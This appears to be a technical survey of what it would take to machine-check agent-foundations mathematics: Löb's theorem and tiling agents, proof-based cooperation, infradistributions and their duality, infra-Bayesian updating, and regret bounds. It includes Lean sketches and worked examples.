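    T.mp (T.mp (T.s _ _ _) (T.mp (T.k _ _) g)) f
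  obtain ⟨l, h₁, h₂⟩ := T.diag a
  have h₃ := trans (T.mp (T.d2 _ _) (T.d1 h₁)) (T.d2 _ _)
  have h₄ := trans (T.mp (T.mp (T.s _ _ _) h₃) (T.d3 l)) h
  exact T.mp h₄ (T.d1 (T.mp h₂ h₄))

theorem obstacle {S B : Type*} (T : ReflectiveTheory S)
    (act : B → S) (G : S)
    (approve : ∀ b, T.Proves (T.imp (T.box (T.imp (act b) G))
      (T.imp (act b) G))) :
    ∀ b, T.Proves (T.imp (act b) G) :=
  fun b => loeb T (approve b)
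```

Here `S` is the type of sentences, `box` is □, and `h₃` and `h₄` are lines 3 and 5 of the derivation. The fields `mp`, `k` and `s` supply ordinary propositional reasoning.

However, this structure doesn't require `box` to mean provability. If `box` turns every sentence into 0 = 0, all the conditions still hold, and Löb's theorem becomes trivial. A faithful formalization has to code a real theory's formulas and proofs as numbers, define "y codes a proof of x" in arithmetic, build □ from that definition, and prove the derivability conditions. D3 is usually the hardest, because T has to prove a fact about its own proofs.

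Natarajan Shankar was the first to check Gödel's first incompleteness theorem by computer, in 1986. Russell O'Connor proved that theorem in Rocq in 2005, but he assumed several of the facts needed for the second. Lawrence Paulson proved both theorems in Isabelle in 2015, using a theory of finite sets instead of arithmetic.

In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) describe the first complete proofs of both incompleteness theorems within arithmetic that they know of. They finished both in Lean on 4 September 2024, without AI-generated code, as part of the Formalized Formal Logic project. The second theorem covers any suitable consistent theory that contains IΣ₁, a fragment of Peano arithmetic with limited induction. To avoid writing long derivations inside arithmetic, they show that a sentence is true in every model of the theory, and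 the completeness theorem then guarantees that a derivation exists. In April 2025 they added Solovay's theorem, which identifies the modal logic GL as the exact logic of the provability operator □. The project's library, *Foundation* on Reservoir, also lists Löb's theorem.

In *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025) needed only about 100 lines of Isabelle to prove Löb's theorem, building on Paulson's development. In Rocq they wrote about 2,600 lines and still had to assume the derivability conditions. They had hoped to save work with a form of Church's thesis that gives every computable function a formula in arithmetic, but that axiom only guarantees that Peano arithmetic proves the right value for each particular input. For the successor function, it gives a proof for 0, another for 1 and so on, but no single proof that covers every x, and Löb's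 theorem depends on such general statements. Claims that a result is unformalized can also be out of date, as their June 2025 slides still counted Paulson's proof of the second incompleteness theorem as the only one, nine months after the Lean proof was complete.

In *Löb’s Theorem* (March 2016, according to Gross's *Drafts*), Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein formalized several versions of Löb's theorem in Agda. Their versions are about a type theory in which proofs are programs, so they don't provide a □ for Peano arithmetic.

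The closest work to tiling is in HOL4, where Ramana Kumar and others had already formalized provability in higher-order logic and models of that logic (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used this in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* to implement the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" in HOL4. They assumed a large cardinal, an infinite set so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove it exists. The trusting system therefore has an assumption that the trusted system lacks, as in one step of the finite chain. With an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, they extended the principle to model polymorphism, where the hierarchy plays a role similar to κ's. A tiling theorem would also need an agent that uses the principle to choose actions.

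### What a tiling theorem would add

The finite chain is probably the easiest construction to add to the Lean library. Saitou and Noguchi's definition of a provability predicate already lets one theory prove statements about proofs in another. A project would have to define each Tₙ and prove that its axioms can be recognized in arithmetic. If there are infinitely many possible actions, separate axioms □φ → φ are too weak, because the agent needs a single sentence that covers every action. The theories then need axioms of the form ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)).

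The infinite chains and T_κ are harder to define because their axioms refer to theories that are still being defined. Lean rejects definitions that refer to themselves directly in this way. The project would instead use the diagonal lemma to find a formula that describes the axioms, including the ones that contain that formula. T_κ also needs a symbol outside the ordinary language of arithmetic, and Saitou and Noguchi's version of the second incompleteness theorem only covers theories in that language.

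Finally, an agent model has to connect □ to behavior. In the code above, `act b` is just a sentence with no link to a program. A full theorem would describe the world, the passing of time and the successor's program in arithmetic, and T would have to prove that the program acts only after finding a suitable proof. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* has a Lean project on a related subject with no missing proofs or added axioms, but its listed checked results cover computation, oracles and the number of questions a learner needs, not one agent trusting another's proofs.

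### Cooperation from the same theorem

Proof-based cooperation is easier to formalize because the world contains only two programs, each of which can read the other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof in T that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Let φ mean that two copies of this program cooperate with each other. If T proves φ, each copy finds the proof and cooperates. T can prove this from the program's code, so T proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ, so both copies cooperate.

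Bárász and colleagues developed this idea in 2014 for programs that can search through all proofs. Berns formalized their agents in Lean in 2026, according to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). Real programs can search only for proofs up to some length k. Duclaux and colleagues formalized this bounded case, and they believe they are the first to do so.

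They also settled what happens when DupocBot, which defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates, meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. In their proof system, swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns any proof into another of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so their searches succeed or fail together and they choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, for every k. The argument relies on a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically, so it may not hold in others.

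Proof length is still a difficulty. Where an outcome depends on an open question about proof length, the Lean theorem includes that dependence as a condition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists the general question as an open problem: given a k-symbol proof of □φ → φ, how long might the shortest proof of φ be? An explicit answer for a standard proof system could help show how large k must be before two copies cooperate.

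## What would it take to formalize infradistributions and their duality?

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, relies on functional analysis, whereas tiling agents need a logic that can describe its own proofs. Functional analysis extends linear algebra to spaces of functions and measures. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes the theory as one of reinforcement learning for cases where the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. Such an agent can't trust any single probability distribution, so it considers a set of them and plans for the worst one.

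As of early October 2026, there appears to be no public formalization of infradistributions, the basic objects of infra-Bayesianism, or of the older credal sets and coherent lower previsions that they generalize. The closest work is in program verification, where HOL4 and Isabelle have libraries for programs that make both random and worst-case choices.

### A coin with an unknown bias

A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Suppose that a coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, and that a bet f pays f(heads) or f(tails). Its worst-case expectation is

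h(f) = min [p · f(heads) + (1 − p) · f(tails)], over all p from 0.3 to 0.6.

A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3, and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.4. These values add up to 0.7, but a bet that pays 1 either way is worth 1, so h is not linear. It is concave, meaning that a mixture of two bets is worth at least the average of their values. For example, half of each bet pays 0.5 for certain, so the mixture is worth 0.5, which is more than the average of 0.35.

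One can also recover the credal set from h. The lowest chance of heads is h(heads) = 0.3, and the highest is 1 − h(tails) = 0.6. In general, a functional h comes from a credal set on finitely many outcomes exactly when it is a coherent lower prevision, which means that it meets three conditions:

- h(f) is at least the smallest payoff of f.
- h(cf) = c · h(f) for every c ≥ 0.
- h(f + g) ≥ h(f) + h(g).

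*A polarity theory for sets of desirable gambles* (Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar correspondence between sets of probabilities and sets of "almost desirable" gambles, which are those whose worst-case expectation isn't negative. For this coin, a gamble that wins 70 cents on heads and loses 30 cents on tails is only just in the set, because its worst-case expectation is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. Both this correspondence and the one for infradistributions follow from the duality theory of convex sets.

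### Measures with a constant term

Kosoy and Appel replace each probability distribution with a pair (m, b), where m is a measure whose total need not be 1 and b is a number. The pair values a function f at m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f. The constant b is a payoff that the agent gets whatever f is. A set H of such pairs gives the functional

h(f) = inf [m(f) + b], over all (m, b) in H.

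Here X is a compact metric space, such as a finite set or the set of infinite sequences of coin flips, and f is a continuous function from X to [0, 1].

Different sets can give the same h. To get exactly one set for each h, Kosoy and Appel add every pair that can be included without changing h, even some in which m is a signed measure, which can take negative values. An sa-measure is a pair for which m(f) + b is never negative. Equivalently, b is at least the total size of m's negative part. Adding an sa-measure to a member of H can't lower that member's value at any f, so including the sum in H leaves the infimum unchanged.

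An infradistribution is a set H that meets five conditions:

- H is non-empty, convex, and closed in the weak topology, where mₙ converges to m if mₙ(f) converges to m(f) for every continuous f.
- A member of H plus any sa-measure is also in H.
- Minimal members, which are not the sum of another member and a nonzero sa-measure, have no negative part.
- h is uniformly continuous. In a *bounded* infradistribution, the minimal members' total masses also have a common upper bound.
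- h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.

When X has a single outcome, only one probability distribution exists, but the constant lets h be any continuous, concave, increasing function on [0, 1] with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Each pair is a line with slope m and intercept b, and h is the infimum of these lines. For example, the lines 2x and 1 give h(x) = min(2x, 1). The function √x is also an infradistribution, but its tangents become steeper without limit near zero, so it isn't a bounded infradistribution. None of the lines for √x has the value 0 at x = 0, so a formal definition has to use an infimum rather than a minimum.

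### The duality theorem

The duality theorem is that bounded infradistributions correspond one to one with functionals h that are concave, monotone and Lipschitz, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Lipschitz means that h(f) changes by at most a fixed multiple, λ, of the change in f. The general version requires only uniform continuity instead. The infradistribution H corresponding to h is the set of all affine functions that lie on or above h, which are the pairs (m, b) such that m(f) + b is at least h(f) for all f.

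In the direction from sets to functionals, weak compactness and Hahn–Banach separation do the work:

1. Each pair gives an affine function of f, and an infimum of affine functions is concave.
2. The minimal members are monotone and Lipschitz, so h is too if the minimal members alone determine it. This requires every member M to be a minimal member plus an sa-measure. The members that differ from M by subtracting an sa-measure have bounded mass, so by the Banach–Alaoglu theorem they form a weakly compact set. Choose the one with the smallest value at the constant function ½. It is minimal, because every nonzero sa-measure has a positive value there.
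3. Suppose M is not in H. The Hahn–Banach theorem gives a continuous linear functional φ that is smaller at M than anywhere in H, by some margin. It can't be negative at any sa-measure, since adding large multiples of that sa-measure to a member of H would make φ as low as one liked. It must therefore have the form c · (m(f) + b) for some c > 0 and some allowed f. So M's value at f is below h(f), and M is not above h. Recovering a set from h therefore gives back exactly H.

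The original proof of step 2 uses Zorn's lemma, but the function ½ makes it unnecessary. The original proof of step 3 defines f by applying φ to point masses and shows that f is continuous and stays between 0 and 1. It doesn't show that φ and f agree on measures that aren't point masses. They do, because combinations of point masses come arbitrarily close to any measure in the weak topology, but Lean would require a proof of this.

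The original proofs also use sequences to check whether sets are closed. If X is infinite, no metric gives the weak topology on all signed measures, so sequences aren't enough in general. They are enough for sa-measures, because the total mass of the positive and negative parts of m in an sa-measure (m, b) is at most m(1) + 2b. The sa-measures near any given one therefore have bounded mass, and a metric gives the weak topology on sets of bounded mass. Lean's library handles limits with filters, which work in any topology, so a project could avoid sequences.

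In the other direction, one starts with h and defines H as the set of affine functions above it. It's easy to see that H is closed and convex and that adding an sa-measure to a member gives another member. The hard parts are showing that the infimum over H is h again and that the minimal members have no negative part and bounded mass. The original proof uses a theorem about convex conjugates for the first part and long separate arguments for the others. For bounded infradistributions, a single construction is enough:

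1. Extend h to all continuous functions f by ĥ(f) = sup [h(g) − λ · max(0, max(g − f))], where g ranges over continuous functions from X to [0, 1]. The extension is still concave, monotone and Lipschitz, and it agrees with h where h was already defined.
2. Suppose an affine function φ lies above h on some convex set of [0, 1]-valued functions. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, there is an affine function ψ that lies above ĥ everywhere and below φ on that set.
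3. Since ĥ is monotone and Lipschitz, the linear part of ψ never gives a negative value to a non-negative function, and gives at most λ to the constant 1.
4. By the Riesz–Markov theorem, such a linear functional is integration against a measure. So ψ is a pair (m, b) with no negative part and a mass of at most λ.

If φ is a minimal member of H, then ψ must equal φ, so φ has the required form. If the convex set contains only the function f₀ and φ(f₀) = h(f₀), then ψ(f₀) = h(f₀), so the infimum is correct.

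Dualities of this kind are easy to get slightly wrong. Goubault-Larrecq's *Isomorphism Theorems between Models of Mixed Choice (Revised)* (2024) proves a related equivalence for programs that combine random and nondeterministic choices, also using Hahn–Banach theorems. One lemma in the version published in 2017 had a wrong proof, and the corrected lemma is slightly less general.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

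An agent that learns that an event E has happened should update h. Let g be the payoff that its plan would have earned if E had not happened, and let f⋆g be the function that equals f on E and g elsewhere. The updated functional is

h_E(f) = [h(f⋆g) − h(0⋆g)] / P, where P = h(1⋆g) − h(0⋆g).

For a single probability distribution, g cancels and this is Bayes' rule, but g matters for a set of distributions because which one is worst may depend on what happens outside E.

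Suppose one third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball. If it's yellow, the agent gets 75 cents. Otherwise the agent learns that it isn't yellow and bets on red or black for $1. Let p be the chance of drawing a black ball, which could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

Before the draw, a plan to bet on black is worth p + 0.75(2/3 − p), which is at least 50 cents. A plan to bet on red is worth only 33 cents if there are no yellow balls, so the agent should plan to bet on black. But suppose it then hears that the ball isn't yellow and applies Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The chance of red is now at least 1/3, while the chance of black may be zero, so the agent abandons its plan and bets on red.

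The infra-Bayesian update moves the payoff from yellow into the constant term and divides everything by P, which is 5/6 here. The two extreme cases become:

| Chance of black before the draw | Weight on red | Weight on black | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

A bet is worth its weight plus the constant. Betting on red is worth 0.4 in the first row and 1 in the second, so its worst case is 0.4. Betting on black is worth 0.8 in the first row and 0.6 in the second, so its worst case is 0.6, and the agent keeps to its plan of betting on black. Without the constants, black would be worth 0 in the second row and the agent would switch to red. The weights in the first row add up to 1.2, so the result isn't a credal set, even though the agent started with one.

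In general, h(f⋆g) = h(0⋆g) + P · h_E(f). If P is positive, the agent ranks its options after the update exactly as it ranked the corresponding plans before. The equation is a rearrangement of the definition of h_E, so proving it would take about one line in Lean. However, P can be zero when nothing the agent does after E makes a difference in the worst case. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so the update formula would then return a functional with h_E(1) = 0, which is not an infradistribution. A formal definition of updating should therefore require a proof that P > 0.

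The event E must also make f⋆g continuous. This holds for any event that depends on finitely many coin flips in an infinite sequence. For other cases, Kosoy and Appel replace the event with a continuous likelihood L between 0 and 1, and define f⋆g as Lf + (1 − L)g. They also restrict the updated infradistribution to the region where L is positive. In Lean, this restriction would change the infradistribution's type with every observation, so it would be easier to keep X as the underlying space and prove that values of f outside the region don't matter.

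### What Mathlib supplies

The duality theorem for compact spaces needs less measure theory than it appears to. A project can define m as a continuous linear functional on the continuous functions, which in Lean is an element of `WeakDual ℝ C(X, ℝ)`. Mathlib already has the weak topology on this type and the Banach–Alaoglu theorem. The project then needs Riesz–Markov only to show that the minimal members are measures.

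| Ingredient | In Mathlib | Role in a project on compact spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Signed measures | `SignedMeasure`, with the split into positive and negative parts | Avoidable, by using functionals |
| Finite measures | `FiniteMeasure`, with the weak topology | Interpreting minimal members |
| Hahn–Banach separation | Several versions, including one for open convex sets | Both directions of the duality |
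| Riesz–Markov | The version for positive functionals | Turning ψ into a measure |
| Prokhorov's theorem | Tightness and the Lévy–Prokhorov metric; a project should check for the full theorem | Not needed |
| Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric | Apparently missing | Not needed for duality |
| Convex conjugates | Apparently no general theory | Avoidable, by extending h as above |

Prokhorov's theorem describes which sets of probability distributions have compact closure, and the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. Later parts of infra-Bayesianism use this metric, so a larger library would eventually need it.

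### Which definition to formalize

The functional is the better primary definition. Its conditions are short:

```lean
def unitFunctions (X : Type*) [TopologicalSpace X] : Set C(X, ℝ) :=
  {f | ∀ x, f x ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1}

structure Infradistribution (X : Type*) [TopologicalSpace X]
    [CompactSpace X] where
  h : C(X, ℝ) → ℝ
  concave : ConcaveOn ℝ (unitFunctions X) h
  mono : MonotoneOn h (unitFunctions X)
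  lipschitz : ∃ K, LipschitzOnWith K h (unitFunctions X)
  zero : h 0 = 0
  one : h 1 = 1
  outside : ∀ f, f ∉ unitFunctions X → h f = 0
```

This is the bounded version. The last condition is only a convention that fixes the value of h(f) when f takes values outside [0, 1]. Kosoy and Appel set h(f) to −∞ in that case, but here h has to return a real number. Without the convention, two functionals that agreed on every allowed f could still count as different infradistributions, and the correspondence with sets would no longer be one to one.

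Most operations are also easier to define on functionals. To mix two infradistributions, we average their values of h, whereas mixing sets means choosing a pair from each, averaging the pairs, and checking that the result meets all five conditions. The sets are still useful for interpretation because they show which distributions the agent is guarding against, so the duality theorem should be one of the first results in the library.

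A project could instead cover only credal sets. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later introduction to the theory, does this in its third part for simplicity. Its fourth part uses credal sets to describe uncertain transitions between states, and only the fifth introduces more general objects, when it turns to problems in which a predictor anticipates the agent's choice. Credal sets on a finite X are the easiest to formalize, since they need only finite-dimensional geometry. But updating can turn a credal set into something more general, as the urn example shows, so a library limited to credal sets couldn't state the update rule.

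The choice between compact and Polish spaces affects the definition. A Polish space is a separable space with a complete metric, such as the natural numbers or the real line. Suppose X is the natural numbers and h is a generalized limit, a monotone linear functional on bounded sequences that gives every convergent sequence its limit. Then h(1) = 1, but changing a sequence at finitely many numbers doesn't change its value under h. No measure can represent h, because each number would have measure zero, and so would the whole space. A definition for Polish spaces therefore needs an extra condition that some compact part of X nearly determines h. The Polish case also requires Prokhorov's theorem. Compact spaces are enough for a first project, because infinite sequences of observations from a finite set form a compact space.

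Kosoy and Appel have also changed their published definitions. They first used the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric to decide which sets of signed measures were closed, and later replaced it with the weak topology. The two agree for probability distributions on a compact space but not for signed measures. For example, let mₙ put weight n at the point 1/n² and weight −n at 0. The metric distance from mₙ to the zero measure is at most n · 1/n² = 1/n, so mₙ converges to zero in the metric. But the integral of √x under mₙ is n · 1/n = 1 for every n, so mₙ doesn't converge to zero weakly. Someone who formalizes the old definition could therefore prove a different theorem without making any errors in their Lean code.

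A second instalment by Vanessa and Diffractor, the forum names of Kosoy and Appel, collected further results about infradistributions. A later post replaced its section on the topology on infradistributions, because some of the results were wrong or were about the wrong topology. More recent work often uses losses instead of payoffs, so the worst case is a maximum. Its basic objects are sets of contributions, which are measures with total mass at most 1. A blueprint would have to choose one convention and translate theorems from the others.

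If printed, the definitions and theorems in the original forum exposition would fill roughly 20 pages, and the proofs up to the duality theorem would fill about 15 more.

### Infra-Bayesian logic

Some parts of the theory are not ready for a proof assistant. Kosoy suggested treating beliefs as statements in a new logic, partly to measure how complex a hypothesis is by the length of its description. Each belief is a closed convex set of contributions that contains every contribution smaller than one of its members. In this logic, "and" is intersection, and "or" is the smallest convex set that contains both beliefs.

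The higher-order version of the logic also has beliefs about beliefs, so the beliefs over a space must form a space of the same kind. Kosoy wanted every logical operation to be a continuous map between such spaces, but "and" isn't continuous. Suppose one belief is that a number is certainly ½ − 1/n, and another is that it's certainly ½ + 1/n. They contradict each other for every n, but as n grows, both approach the belief that the number is certainly ½, which doesn't contradict itself. "For all" has the same problem, and so does pullback, which turns a belief about f(x) into a belief about x.

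Researchers tried other definitions, but each one failed. If discontinuous maps are allowed, pulling back along two maps in turn can give a different result from pulling back along their composite. For example, let f send x to 0, ½ or 1 depending on which third of the interval [0, 1] contains it, and let g send y to 0 if y < ½ and to 1 otherwise. Pulling back the belief that g(f(x)) ≤ ½ along the composite gives x ≤ 1/3, after adding the endpoint to make the set closed. Pulling it back along g first gives y < ½, which becomes y ≤ ½ when closed, and pulling that back along f gives x ≤ 2/3.

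Another attempt enlarged the sets of contributions so that nearby beliefs would overlap. This made "and" continuous, but it could magnify distances between beliefs by a factor of at least 1.5, and that version allowed maps a factor of at most 1. Raising the limit to 2 broke the composition rule again. The researchers couldn't tell whether the obstacle was technical or a sign of something deeper.

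A Lean semantics for the higher-order logic would need proofs of continuity and the composition rule, but no known definition satisfies both. The first-order logic on finite sets avoids these problems and is enough for the researchers' worked examples, so a project could formalize that part now. It could also formalize the counterexamples, which are short and would let anyone quickly test a new definition.

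## Can infra-Bayesian learning and regret theorems be formalized?

Most infra-Bayesian learning and regret theorems can be formalized, and many should be easier than the duality theorem. They usually need only credal sets, and a few need only finite sums. None appears to have a public machine-checked proof as of early October 2026, but Lean's libraries already contain most of the probability theory involved.

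### Learning a guarantee

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* is the second part of the sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*. It explains the basic terms with a bird that steps on levers to get seeds:

- A history is a finite list of actions and the observations that followed them.
- A policy chooses the next action after each history.
- An environment gives the probabilities of the next observation after each history and action.
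- The total reward is (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), where the discount factor γ is below 1. If every reward is between 0 and 1, so is the total.

The sequence uses losses instead of rewards, but this only reverses the signs.

Each hypothesis in the classical theory is one environment, whereas in infra-Bayesianism it is a law, which is in effect a set of environments. A policy's guarantee under a law is its expected total reward in the worst environment in the set. The policy's regret under that law is the best guarantee any policy has, minus the policy's own guarantee.

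Suppose a bird can use two levers. One releases seeds with probability 0.5, and the other with a probability that may change at every step but stays between 0.4 and 0.9. The best probability the bird can guarantee is 0.5. If it always uses the second lever, it guarantees only 0.4, so its regret is 0.1. If the bird doesn't know which lever is which, there are two possible laws, and it must learn which one is true.

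A trap is a state that keeps regret above some fixed level however close γ is to 1. There is one in the AIXI example where the first move decides between a reward of 1 forever and 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know whether left or right is the good move, and goes left with probability p, its regret is 1 − p in the environment where left is good and p in the one where right is good, so it is at least 1/2 in one of them.

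A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies, one for each γ, whose regret under every law in the class tends to zero as γ approaches 1. The two environments above are not learnable as separate laws. A single law containing both is trivially learnable, because no deterministic policy can guarantee any reward and so none has any regret. Low regret therefore means that an agent does about as well as it can guarantee under its hypotheses, and that guarantee may be low.

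### An optimal agent learns whatever can be learned

The sequence's main learnability theorem concerns a countable, learnable class of laws. Each law i has a positive prior weight ζᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. For each γ, the optimal policy is one that maximizes the weighted average of its guarantees. Under the theorem, these optimal policies learn every law in the class.

The proof is almost the same as for Hutter's self-optimization theorem, with regret in place of shortfall. Because the class is learnable, there are policies whose weighted average regret tends to zero. Regret is a constant minus the guarantee, so the optimal policies minimize the average regret, and theirs tends to zero too. No regret is negative and every law has a positive weight, so the regret under each law must also tend to zero. The proof is slightly shorter than Hutter's, because the quantity to maximize is a weighted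 sum by definition, whereas the AIXI version must first prove that a policy's value in the mixture is one. In Lean, the core of the theorem doesn't mention environments at all:

```lean
open Filter Topology in
theorem optimal_learns {P : Type*} (ζ : ℕ → ℝ) (pos : ∀ i, 0 < ζ i)
    (summable : Summable ζ) (regret : ℕ → ℕ → P → ℝ)
    (bound : ∀ i k p, regret i k p ∈ Set.Icc (0 : ℝ) 1)
    (learner optimal : ℕ → P)
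    (learns : ∀ i, Tendsto (fun k => regret i k (learner k)) atTop (𝓝 0))
    (best : ∀ k, ∑' i, ζ i * regret i k (optimal k) ≤
      ∑' i, ζ i * regret i k (learner k)) (i : ℕ) :
    Tendsto (fun k => regret i k (optimal k)) atTop (𝓝 0) := by
  sorry
```

Here `regret i k p` is the regret of policy `p` under law `i` at the `k`th discount factor in a sequence approaching 1. A faithful version would have to define `regret` from a set of environments, which would be most of the work.

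The proof published with the sequence has a small gap. It is a proof by contradiction and assumes that if a policy fails to learn, its regret converges to a positive number, but the regret might oscillate forever. The direct argument above avoids this problem. A supporting lemma also indexes policies by infinite histories where it should use finite ones. As written, the lemma is false because there are uncountably many infinite histories.

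A project must also show that an optimal policy exists. For ordinary environments, *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* uses the product topology on policies and the dominated convergence theorem. The infra-Bayesian version adds a metric on credal sets. With discounted rewards, a direct estimate is enough. If two policies agree on all histories shorter than n, their expected rewards in any environment differ by at most γⁿ, because the later rewards have total weight γⁿ. Their guarantees therefore also differ by at most γⁿ, so the guarantee is a continuous function of the policy. With finitely many actions and observations, the space of policies is compact, so some policy attains the maximum.

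This argument doesn't require the set of environments to be closed or convex. It also works when policies are total functions of type `List (A × O) → A`. The sequence instead defines each policy only on histories that policy could produce, and a reader pointed out that the sequence then described the space of policies incorrectly.

### A regret bound with explicit constants

Regret bounds show how long learning takes, which the learnability theorem does not. The simplest regret bounds are for bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms, and earlier choices don't affect which arms are available later. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), each arm has an unknown credal set of distributions over outcomes, and an adversary chooses a distribution from that set each time the agent uses the arm. Later papers call these problems robust bandits.

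*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) proves a bound for a linear version. Arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the arm and the average outcome must satisfy. For example, if the arm is a price and the outcome consists of sales and costs, the equations might determine average sales from the price without constraining costs.

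After rescaling both balls to radius 1, the bound is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

T·V* − Σ r(xₜ, yₜ) ≤ 4λ(J + 1) + G²B²T / (4λ).

The left side is the regret over T rounds. V* is the best guarantee per round, and r(xₜ, yₜ) is the reward from arm xₜ and outcome yₜ. The other symbols are:

- d_X and d_D are the dimensions of the arms and outcomes, and q = 1 + d_X + d_D.
- J is q · log₂(1 + 3T/q), rounded up. It limits how many times the learner updates.
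- B² = 1 + 8J · d_D · ln(2d_D T²/δ) accounts for random noise in the outcomes.
- G = √3 · (1 + 1/S) · ‖b‖, where b contains the reward's coefficients for the outcome. S is between 0 and 1 and is small if the solutions of the equations come close to only grazing the ball of outcomes, where a small error in the equations can greatly change which outcomes they allow.
- λ is √T, rounded up.

In the simplest case, the arm and the outcome are each one number between −1 and 1, the reward is the outcome, and the average outcome is θ times the arm for some unknown θ. The learner only has to find out whether θ is positive or negative. Then q = 3, S = 1 and ‖b‖ = 1. With δ = 0.01, the bound gives:

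| Rounds | Bound on regret per round |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 47.7 |
| 10 billion | 1.24 |
| 1 trillion | 0.17 |

Regret per round can't exceed 2 here, so the bound is useless until after about 3 billion rounds. This is partly because λ = √T is a poor choice for these constants. The proof works for any positive λ, and using λ = 17√T reduces the bound at 10 billion rounds from 1.24 to 0.14. The growth rate can't improve by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which √T is the best possible rate.

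### How the proof works

The learner represents an arm and an outcome by the vector w = (1, x, y), and keeps a matrix V that records which directions it has explored. The quantity p(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w is small in well-explored directions. The learner chooses the arm with the largest value of

min over y of [r(x, y) + λ · p(x, y)].

The algorithm assumes the worst outcome but gives a bonus to unfamiliar outcomes, which favors unexplored arms. It plays the chosen arm for a block of n rounds, until n · p(x, ȳ) reaches 1, where ȳ is the average outcome in the block. Then it adds n · w̄w̄ᵀ to V, where w̄ = (1, x, ȳ), and chooses again.

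1. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits how far an average of noisy outcomes is likely to be from the average of their true means, even if each distribution depends on the past. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every interval of rounds at once.
2. Only noise can make V large in directions that violate the true equations. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, any (1, x, y) is therefore within B√p of satisfying them, so the arm's guarantee is at most r(x, y) + GB√p.
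3. GB√p is at most λp + G²B²/(4λ). Since the learner chose the arm with the best score, V* − r(x, y) is also at most λp + G²B²/(4λ) for every outcome y.
4. The stopping rule keeps n · p(x, ȳ) at or below 4, so a block of n rounds has a regret of at most 4λ + nG²B²/(4λ).
5. Each completed block at least doubles the determinant of V, which can't exceed (1 + 3T/q)^q. There are therefore at most J completed blocks and one unfinished block. Adding up their regrets gives the bound.

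The proof doesn't need a theory of stopping times, even though blocks end at random times, because step 1 covers every interval. A separate difficulty in Lean would be choosing an arm when several tie for the best score. If the learner chose arbitrarily, its choice might not be a measurable function of the history, and its expected reward would then be undefined. One solution is to list the arms with rational coordinates and take the first whose score is within 1/T of the maximum. Kosoy and Pathak already prove that an error of this size adds at most 1 to the total regret.

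Their headline theorem also claims that the learner runs in polynomial time. The proof of this part uses Sion's minimax theorem, which allows a minimum and a maximum to be exchanged under convexity conditions, to turn the choice of arm into a single maximization problem. It then solves that problem with Daniel Bienstock's algorithm for problems with a few quadratic constraints. The running-time proof assumes that every observed outcome is a rational number with a short description, but this condition is missing from the headline theorem. A formalization would have to add it and build on a machine model, so it makes sense to prove the regret bound separately.

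Kosoy and Pathak obtained a bound proportional to T^(2/3) mostly by themselves. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then used their notes to improve it to √T, and AI models drafted the proofs in the appendix. This makes the paper a good candidate for machine-checking.

### Finite problems and another prediction market

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, cover a much wider range of problems. For rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the regret by

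2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

Their learner keeps an estimate of how the environment behaves. β bounds the estimate's total error, and α bounds how much it overestimates rewards. The term dec(ε), the decision-estimation coefficient, measures how much regret is still possible under hypotheses that the learner's next action would barely distinguish from its estimate. For N hypotheses and finitely many possible observations, Appel and Kosoy prove

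β ≤ ln(2N/δ) and α ≤ √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

With 1,000 hypotheses, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is at most 14.5 and α is at most about 5,400. The last two terms therefore add less than 0.01 per round, and the rest depends on the problem.

The estimates come from a prediction market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy trace partly to work on logical induction. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the market chooses probabilities that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true, its bettor profits in expectation whenever the estimate is far from what the hypothesis allows. That bettor's wealth can never exceed the market's total, so the total error is limited. Another bettor profits when rewards are overestimated.

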